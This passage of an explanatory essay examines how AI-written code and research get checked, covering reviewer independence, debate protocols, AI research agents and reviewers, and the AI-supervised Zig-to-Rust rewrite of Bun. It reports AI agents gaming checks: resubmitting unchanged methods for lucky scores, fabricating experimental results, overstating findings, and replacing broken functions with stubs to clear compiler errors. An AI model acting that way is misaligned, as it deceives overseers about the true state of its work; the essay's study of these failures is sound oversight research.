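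Another agent, starting with a fresh context, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The library gave identical responses to the two kinds of input, so the flaw did not exist. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about what the program did with altered input. Ten more reviewers reading the same code would probably have made it too, but the test didn't depend on it. The fresh context may have helped, but running the program settled the question.

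Agarwal afterwards required an empirical test before reporting any security flaw to a project. In the resulting procedure, some agents argue that a suspected flaw is real while others try to refute it, and some of the critics see only the claim, not the arguments for it. Claims that survive are tested and then passed to a model from another company. The procedure rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected flaws (79%), but this figure is retrospective, because the procedure changed during the work and Agarwal assigned the earlier rejections to its stages afterwards. On two projects that used the settled version, it rejected 25 of 30 (83%).

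A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, since a procedure that rejected everything would score 100%. Outside projects accepted many of the surviving reports, which is better evidence, but nobody checked how many real flaws the procedure rejected. It rejected at least one, a flaw in an image-colour library that the agents unanimously dismissed because they thought only an impractically large file could trigger it. An agent with a different task, looking for ways to make the flaw practical, found that a small file was enough, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

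The model from another company accounted for only about five of the rejections, but it came last, so it reviewed only what every earlier stage had passed. On one project it also found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that reviewers from a single model family had approved. Agarwal worked alone and never ran the procedure with one stage removed, so the results don't establish how much any stage contributed.

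Tests can mislead as well. On another project, a test seemed to confirm that a library leaked a secret value, but the test had detected a value it had calculated itself. Somebody has to check that a test's result comes from the program and not from the test itself.

### Choosing between another reviewer and another kind of check

In the example at the start of this section, the first reviewer leaves 40 defects among 760 accepted changes. A second reviewer that repeats 60% of its misses catches 16 of them and raises 72 false alarms. If each false alarm takes a developer 15 minutes, that is 18 hours of work, or just over an hour per defect caught, plus the cost of 760 more reviews. This is worthwhile if an average missed defect would waste five hours later. A reviewer that repeats 90% of the first one's misses would catch only 4 defects for the same 18 hours of work. That is four and a half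 hours per defect, which is hardly worthwhile.

A set of tests that catches only half of all defects, but whose errors are independent of the reviewer's, catches 20 of the remaining 40. That is four more than the second reviewer catches, although the reviewer would catch far more than the tests if each worked alone. If the tests reject 2% of sound changes, they also raise only 14 false alarms. Independence is an assumption, and it fails if the tests and the code are based on the same misreading of the specification.

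Before adding a second reviewer, a team can measure how much its errors overlap with the first's by giving both the same set of known defects and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second repeats. If the first reviewer catches 80 of 100 defects, the estimate is based on only 20 misses, so a repeat rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a nearly independent reviewer from a near copy.

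When a claim is about what a program does, as in the OpenSSL case, running the program is usually more useful than getting another opinion. A second reviewer helps more with faults that are hard to test, such as a contradiction in a document or a design that will be difficult to maintain. That reviewer should be a capable model from a different family that hasn't seen the first review, though a person may be better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures suggest that people's errors differ from one another more than models' errors do, but they don't show how far a person's errors overlap with a model's.

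## Reviewing research and arguments that no test can settle

Three test cases overturned ten reviewers' verdict on OpenSSL, but no such test can show whether an experiment supports a paper's conclusion or whether the question was worth a year of work. Someone has to judge the argument, and they may know much less about the subject than the model that wrote it. One proposal is to have a second model argue the other side, so that the judge only has to decide the points where the two models disagree.

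### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides of a question. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone decides which model made the better case.

Suppose an author model claims that the 1,024 numbers in a ledger add up to 51,300, when the true total is 51,200. The judge has no time to add them up. A critic model disputes the total, so the author has to give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the two subtotals must add up to 51,300. At least one must be wrong, because the total is wrong. The author gives 25,500 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,800 for the second, which should be 25,700. The critic picks the second half, the author splits it into two groups of 256 entries with a subtotal for each, and the critic again picks a wrong one. After ten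 steps, a single entry remains. The author says it is 150, but the judge checks the ledger and finds 50.

The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number. The author can move the error around or spread it out, but at least one of its subtotals will be wrong at every step. If the original total had been right, the author could have given true subtotals throughout, and any path the critic chose would have ended at an entry that matched the ledger. One lookup therefore settles whether the total is right, provided the critic can tell which half is wrong, which it can do here just by adding.

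Irving and colleagues also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class the same judge can handle by checking a single proposed solution. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters, one of them honest, chose the pixels.

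### Flaws that neither side can find

Perfect play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate, as Beth Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020).

For example, suppose an author claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. A critic can learn from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. The author divides the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. This is false for one half, but to say which, the critic would have to know roughly where a factor lies. Following the error through repeated halvings to the end would amount to factoring the number, and a critic who guessed would have to guess right about 3,300 times in a row. Here the judge could run the fast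 test too, but for many research claims there is no such test, and the critic has only good general reasons to doubt the conclusion.

The judge can't simply believe a critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about any long argument. A sound argument and an unsound one could both have 100 essential steps that each seem 99% likely to hold. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%.

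*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) changes what the critic has to do. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. It doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. When the claims are simple enough, the judge checks the last one. The prover's payoff is roughly

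s × (y − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high.

In the factoring example, the estimator can give each half of the range a probability of 50%. A prover that doesn't know where the factor lies gains nothing on average by disputing either figure. The judge has no reason to accept the conclusion, because it requires both claims to hold and each has only a 50% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, so a dishonest prover can no longer win just by giving the other side a search that is too hard to carry out.

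The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change its conclusion much. A chain of 100 essential steps is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely, the whole chain is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. An argument is more stable if it rests on many separate observations and would still hold without several of them. Long mathematical proofs are often chains, but a proof checker can verify them instead. We don't know whether most of the research claims people care about have stable arguments, and a true claim without one could lose the debate.

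### Experiments with debate

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the judges hadn't read it. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

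A judge with 88% accuracy is a useful but modest check. If its errors were equally common in both directions, c would be 0.88 and f would be 0.12. With a fifth of incoming claims false, about 3.3% of the accepted ones would still be false, compared with 7.3% at 76% accuracy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Much of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from passing information to the judge. People reviewing a research paper can usually read all of it but lack the skill to evaluate it, so the mixed results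 are probably the better guide to how much debate would help them.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat a stronger opponent, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side wins about ten times out of eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and about 10% of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code. The rates fell further for larger gaps. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but a method that fails about half the time couldn't be the only safeguard on important work.

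In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues) reported that AI was more persuasive than people with professional experience of persuasion, which raises the question of whether people can judge such debates at all. However, changing someone's mind is a different task from leading them to a false answer while an equally able opponent objects. If both debaters are highly persuasive, the result depends on whether the truth gives one of them an advantage, and Khan and colleagues found that it did for questions about stories. The persuasion result is more worrying for consultancy, and for the common practice of letting the author model explain its own work to the person reviewing it. It is also a reason to ask judges to decide a specific point that they can look up, as in the ledger example, instead of giving an overall impression.

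Some researchers already use a looser form of debate. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) compared three ways of having models work on the same problem in economic theory, designing payments that discourage people from manipulating university grades. In the first, a single model wrote a careful proof. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results and an OpenAI model tried to refute them, while numerical simulations ran alongside and a person sorted through the objections. The pair withdrew three of its own false claims, including one about whether the payments would balance. In the third, a team of agents had to flag every gap and get its work past a reviewer, which rejected one of the project's goals. The single model's proof looked the most finished but was the least checked. The comparison illustrates the risk of trusting a proof because it looks finished, but it doesn't measure that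 risk, since it covers one problem and one operator, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the draft is unverified.

### Research graded by people who had answered the same question

Open-ended research has no list of right answers, so checking it requires judges good enough to stand in for one. Ordinary peer review is a weak substitute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the NeurIPS experiments with two committees imply that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were run again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

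Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was meant for. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

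The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, though people had to fix a fault in the agent software. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the literature reviews impressive and the initial hypotheses similar to their own, but said the experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was hard to follow.

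The agent working on tables dropped all six of its approaches within the first fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method will fail. Rerunning the experiments would not have revealed the mistake.

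A reviewer model did point it out. This reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, and the other agents could request reviews from it. Its last review also objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the conclusion. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but never started again with a different approach, although they had used less than half of their model budget. The reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

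Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the verdicts don't show that the reviewer worked and the author model was the problem. A reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. The reviewer's specific objections are better evidence, since many of them matched what the human experts said.

The study has other weaknesses. The graders knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. The researchers repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same problems, though this agent found a realistic dataset, while the first had relied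 mostly on artificial ones. The results are reasonable evidence about these agents on questions of this kind, and the researchers have published the reviews so that other experts can disagree with them.

### What automated reviewers accept

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers check AI-written papers that automated reviewers had accepted. They turned eight award-winning machine learning papers into research tasks and gave them to six autonomous paper-writing systems, which used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short. Three reviewer models assessed the other 37 and accepted ten. Three human reviewers then assessed each of the ten. They mostly recommended rejection, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

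The 59% is a share of reviews, though the paper's summary could give the impression that it is a share of papers. Three people reviewed each paper and could disagree, so the figure can't be used to work out how many of the ten contained such claims. The acceptances also don't prove that the reviewer models were especially poor. Even if all 37 papers deserved rejection, the models rejected 27, a catch rate of 73%. When nearly all incoming papers are bad, most of those a fairly good check accepts will be bad too. With the catch rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% used earlier, and 90% of incoming papers defective, two-thirds of the accepted papers would be defective.

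Across the ten papers, human and automated ratings correlated at only 0.29 for overall quality, which was not statistically significant, and at 0.77 for soundness. Neither correlation is very reliable with so few papers. Leaving out the rejected papers probably lowered both, because human and automated reviewers might have agreed most easily on those.

The human reviewers had a weakness of their own, because a reader who sees only a manuscript has little chance of telling an invented table from a real one. They rated CycleResearcher slightly above the other systems and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system. Yet CycleResearcher only generates text and never runs an experiment. Some of the tasks called for theory or opinion and needed no experiments, but Gaddipati and colleagues warn that this system may report results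 without having run any code. They didn't check the experiments behind any of the papers.

The verdict can also depend heavily on the judge model. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published claims, cites a case in which one judge model rated 14% of AI-written papers comparable to the human original and another rated 82% comparable.

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far involved mostly human authors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a major AI conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper. A model examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code in two of the stages and search the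 web in another. It then combined its findings into a draft review, criticized the draft and revised it. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Respondents chose to take part and knew which review came from the AI, so the survey is better evidence of what they found helpful than of how accurate the reviews were.

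To measure accuracy more directly, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant one error in each of 783 copies of published papers. The full system caught 64% of the errors, and a single prompt caught 43%.

| Kind of planted error | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
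| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system did best on errors of correctness and worst on errors of significance, which was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments. Combining the stages lost some findings. The stage devoted to significance caught 82 of the 154 errors in that category, but the final reviews mentioned only 69. Keeping the full list of objections, even when the summary is short, would avoid this.

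These figures are the share of planted errors that the reviews caught, as judged by another model. They don't include a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often the system would object to sound work or how far to trust a review that finds no errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests on fixed papers may overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can adapt to them.

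### Research with a score to improve

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when researchers had already made that decision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built at Anthropic that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks.

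The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model scored 40% before training and 70% after, the method had closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply when a method barely improves one benchmark. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is only 0.17. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that clearly reduced the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

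Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could see each other's results and trained a model for about half an hour per attempt. Scores rose for all ten failures, but a method can raise a benchmark score without improving the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to measure, so Chen and colleagues also tested the results in other ways.

One check used an additional benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Another check applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the gains persisted. The last check used Petri, a tool that holds multi-turn conversations with a model to try to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results on the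 small models are the cleanest test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. When agents optimized one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Picking the highest of 150 somewhat random scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

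A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from an attempt flagged as cheating. The rate covers only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed each case, also powered the agents.

In an early extension, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72%. Petri supplied both the score that the agent was improving and the final comparison, so this result is weaker evidence of real improvement than the results for the small models, where Petri played no part in the search.

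The scored research depended on people knowing which failures to look for and having trustworthy ways to measure them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important questions in alignment research lack such measures. Someone has to judge whether good benchmark results mean a much more capable model will behave well after release, because releasing it to find out would be unsafe. They also expect AI-written research to contain errors that people are especially likely to miss, because training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others.

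They also describe a problem that can arise even when every study is correct. Suppose five studies each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all five will mislead only once in 100,000 cases. But if the 10% is the chance that an assumption they all share is false, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, all five will mislead together one time in ten. A reviewer who read each study separately and found no fault could still be overconfident by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, think existing forms of debate may not work here because they have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

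### Making research easier to check

Reviewers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for more than a manuscript, most often for code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run. Human research has similar gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them.

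Rerunning a paper's code checks only whether it produces the reported numbers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for the first drafts of five AI-written papers and reproduced the numbers in every one, yet asked for major revisions to four. The main faults were in interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another paper, the agent tested whether a certain kind of data improved its predictions, using scrambled versions of the data as a control. The scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did. The abstract still reported the improvement, ignoring a rule the agent had written beforehand for deciding when such a result would count.

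Logs help with a different problem, which is whether the experiments took place as described. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Newer agents may do this less. Kirgis and colleagues found only five cases in which a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, automated checkers with execution logs detected nearly all of the failures that researchers had deliberately introduced into experiments, but fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code. Logs should come from the system that runs the experiments, since an author model that writes its own log could misreport there too.

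Finding inconsistencies between the paper and the work is easier if each claim points to its evidence. Chen and colleagues required this before an experiment began. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did anything materially different. The system then froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code. A research team could extend the practice to conclusions:

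| Claim | Evidence to attach | What a reviewer can confirm | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method cut errors by 12% | Code, data version, seeds and logs of every run | The code produces the number, and no runs are missing | Whether the comparison was fair |
| The new training data caused the improvement | A run that differs only in the data | The improvement disappears without the data | Whether something else changed with the data |
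| The method works on other models | Results on models chosen in advance | Nobody dropped the failures | Whether those models are varied enough |

A human expert or a debate is most useful for the last column, which is much shorter than the whole paper. Filling in the other columns takes computing time and some work by the author model, which usually costs less than an expert's time.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, recommend using reviewer models for this kind of checking instead of training them to predict the scores people would give. They support the recommendation with a simple model of a conference. Reviewers properly check a share q of the papers, and their scores for those papers reflect true merit. Scores for the rest reflect merit plus random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance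 of merit, their formula for the correlation between scores and merit is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

This formula treats every score as a weighted average of a checked score and an unchecked one. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, as the model's description says, the term should be (1 − q) rather than (1 − q)², and the correlation is lower. With r equal to 1, the correlation is about 0.76 when reviewers check a quarter of the papers and about 0.82 when they check half. If submissions then double while reviewers' capacity stays the same, it falls back to 0.76.

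An AI reviewer raises q if it reruns experiments, but not if it only predicts scores, however many papers it reads. The model overstates this increase because it assumes that checking a paper reveals its true merit, and rerunning experiments can't reveal errors in interpreting the results.

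## Supervising a pipeline by changing its instructions

When a check finds a fault in AI-written work, the supervisor can fix that piece, or change the instruction, guide or review rule that allowed the fault and run the work again.

Suppose models translate 1,000 functions from Python to Rust, and their guide tells them to replace `//`, Python's sign for whole-number division, with Rust's `/`. The two agree for positive numbers. But for −7 divided by 2, Python rounds down to −4, while Rust drops the fraction and gives −3. The supervisor notices the fault in one function, and 200 functions contain a division. At ten minutes each, finding and repairing them would take 33 hours. Correcting the guide and rerunning those 200 translations might take an hour of the supervisor's time. Steering costs less than repair when

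n × r > s + R,

where n is the number of affected outputs, r the cost of repairing one, s the cost of working out the change, and R the cost of rerunning and rechecking the work.

Steering also removes faults that nobody has found yet and prevents the same fault in later work. If a fault shares its cause with no other fault, n is 1 and repair usually takes less work than steering. R can be larger than it looks, because the author model rewrites the functions and may break some that were correct.

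The same example shows how steering can spread a mistake. Without any rule about division, the models might get negative numbers wrong in 20 of the 200 functions, and reviewers might notice the error because the functions differ. With the wrong rule, all 200 are wrong in the same way. Reviewers who check whether the code follows the guide will catch almost none of these errors, because the code does follow it. A guide therefore needs more careful review than any single output, and reviewers need something besides the guide to compare the work with.

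### Bun's porting guide and a trial on three files

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, gives an unusually detailed example. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner supervised AI models that translated Bun, the JavaScript tool he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

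Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and Bun had a long series of bugs from releasing memory twice, using it after releasing it or never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many programs with the first two faults, and Rust releases most memory automatically. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the Rust code as close as possible to the original, leaving improvements for later. Keeping the code close also made the translation easier to check, because every Rust file had a Zig file to compare it with.

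Before any model wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the guide was 600 lines long, and quotes some of its rules. One banned several popular Rust libraries because Bun manages its own input and output. Another required the model writing the code to leave a note wherever Rust's memory rules forced it to rearrange the code, so that people later comparing the Zig and Rust versions wouldn't mistake the change for an error.

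A second guide covered memory. Models read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed how long its memory had to stay valid. Two reviewer models examined each proposal. Reviewers then checked both guides for conflicts, and Sumner read them himself.

The first trial covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each one, an author model wrote the Rust version, two reviewer models compared its behaviour with the original's and checked that it followed the guides, and a fourth model applied their corrections. A trial this small will probably reveal common faults but miss rare ones. Three files picked at random have an 87.5% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects half of all files, but only about a 3% chance if the fault affects one file in 100.

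### One author model and two reviewers

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The models shared one copy of the project. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, including those of other models, and another ran a command that discarded changes. The trial had probably involved too few models for this to happen. Separate copies for every model would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands and any slow ones. Then he divided the work among four copies, with 16 models on each.

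At its fastest, this arrangement produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers examined every line before the system saved it. They worked in separate sessions, without seeing the author model's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner says he separated the roles because the model that wrote the code would be biased toward accepting it, a tendency Shao and colleagues had also seen with proofs.

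One of the faults they caught occurred when Bun was closing a connection. The Rust code handed a piece of memory to another library, which would finish closing the connection a moment later, but Rust automatically released that memory as soon as the handover was complete. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to it and released it a second time. The code still compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a library in another language will do. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a technical analysis by a supporter of the rewrite who used two AI models as arbiters, traces the correction in Bun's current code.

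Both reviewers were also Claude, so they may have missed some of the same faults. Sumner doesn't report how often one found a fault that the other missed.

### Compiler errors as a list of work

None of the code worked at first. The Zig version had been a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Some parts had circular dependencies. After the models resolved these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

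Sumner used the compiler errors as a to-do list. For each package, the system ran the compiler once, saved the errors and sorted them by file. Sixteen groups of four models then worked through the list. In each group, one model fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the reviewers' corrections, so half of the 64 models only reviewed. Gergely estimated that this stage took about 12 hours, much of it while the team slept.

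The compiler was useful here because it showed where each error was and when it was gone. But it checks only whether code follows the rules of the language, and code can follow them without doing what it should. When the models were told to get every package to compile, they began substituting stubs for functions that had errors. A stub has the name, inputs and result type that the rest of the program expects, but it doesn't do the function's work. The number of errors fell as it would have if the models had translated the functions properly.

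The models also wrote suspiciously long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it and to demand that the author model fix the code. He says the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

With so many models at work, adding one sentence to the reviewers' instructions took less work than finding and repairing stubs by hand. However, the rule targets the comment accompanying a stub, so a stub without a comment could still get through. Sumner gives no count of stubs before and after the change. At least one placeholder with a different purpose survived. It set the size of a table of file names, and a comment in the code described it as a temporary stand-in. It later caused a fault that real projects ran into.

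### The test suite on six platforms

Once the code compiled, the models had to get Bun to print its version number and then run each of its main commands. For every crash, the system saved a record of where the program had failed, one model proposed a fix, and two others reviewed it. The test suite followed, in batches of about 100 randomly chosen files.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Some tests started 10,000 processes or wrote gigabytes of data. Asking the models to run them carefully wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit how much memory and processor time each group could use. The operating system enforces such limits whether or not a model follows its instructions,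 but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The system then ran the suite on build servers for six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Individual platforms kept passing and failing again until 14 May, when one build passed on all six.

Before merging the code, Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, because a model told to remove every failure can do so by skipping the tests that fail. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

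That figure doesn't cover tests that someone changed. Techzine's Dutch news report *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* mentions critics who complained that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Such a change can be legitimate. One test required Bun to stop with an error when it read a file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Neither Sumner nor Techzine lists the changed tests, so outsiders can't easily tell corrections from weakened tests.

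### Merging a million lines

Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, 11 days after starting. The change added 1,009,272 lines in 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes). At Anthropic's public prices, the models' work would have cost about $165,000, or 16 cents per added line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and everything that happened after the merge. A commenter in a forum discussion of the rewrite argued that a conventional rewrite would have produced code in normal Rust style, while Bun's team still had that work to do. This is a fair objection to comparing the cost with that of a year of engineers' work. The merged code also wasn't released right away. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It had also run generated inputs through Bun's parsers 100 billion times,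 which led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

If a person can carefully compare 500 lines an hour with the original, a million lines would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The whole project lasted 264 hours, including nights, so Sumner could not have compared every line himself. Instead, he checked whether the reviewers were correctly catching differences between the Zig and Rust code and enforcing the two guides. He also read a lot of the code with the two versions side by side, and watched the models' output throughout for signs that an instruction had gone wrong.

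Sumner could learn which faults the reviewers had missed only from the code they had accepted. He doesn't say how much of that code he read or how many faults he found in it, so the reviewers' catch rate can't be estimated from his account. His judgement also depended on years of work on Bun. A supervisor who didn't know the Zig code would have been much worse at telling a real difference from a harmless one.

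### Nineteen known regressions

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One involved an assertion, a line of code that checks something the programmer expects to be true and stops the program if it isn't. An assertion in Bun added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page when a developer edits the code, and checked that the file had landed in the right place. In Zig, both steps happened in every version of the program. The models translated the line using Rust's `debug_assert!`, which runs only in the debug version developers use for testing. The compiler removes the whole line from the release version to make it run faster.

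In Bun, the instruction to add the file to the list was inside a check, and the release version left out such checks. The file was therefore never added, just as nobody would close a valve if the only instruction to close it were part of a safety check that a manager had dropped. As a result, page refreshing broke in some projects that used React, a popular web library. The debug version worked correctly, so no test of that version could have revealed the fault. A reviewer who compared the two lines would have seen an almost word-for-word translation.

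Steering suits this fault better than a single repair. Any other assertion that did necessary work would have failed the same way, so the useful response is to add a rule to the porting guide and search the code for similar lines. Sumner describes three more regressions in detail:

| Part of Bun | What changed in translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text stored in two-byte units | The Zig code ignored a leftover single byte, but the Rust function stopped the program | Some malformed text crashed Bun |
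| Coloured text in the terminal | The Zig code processed colour markers before inserting names, and the Rust code did so afterwards | The package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |
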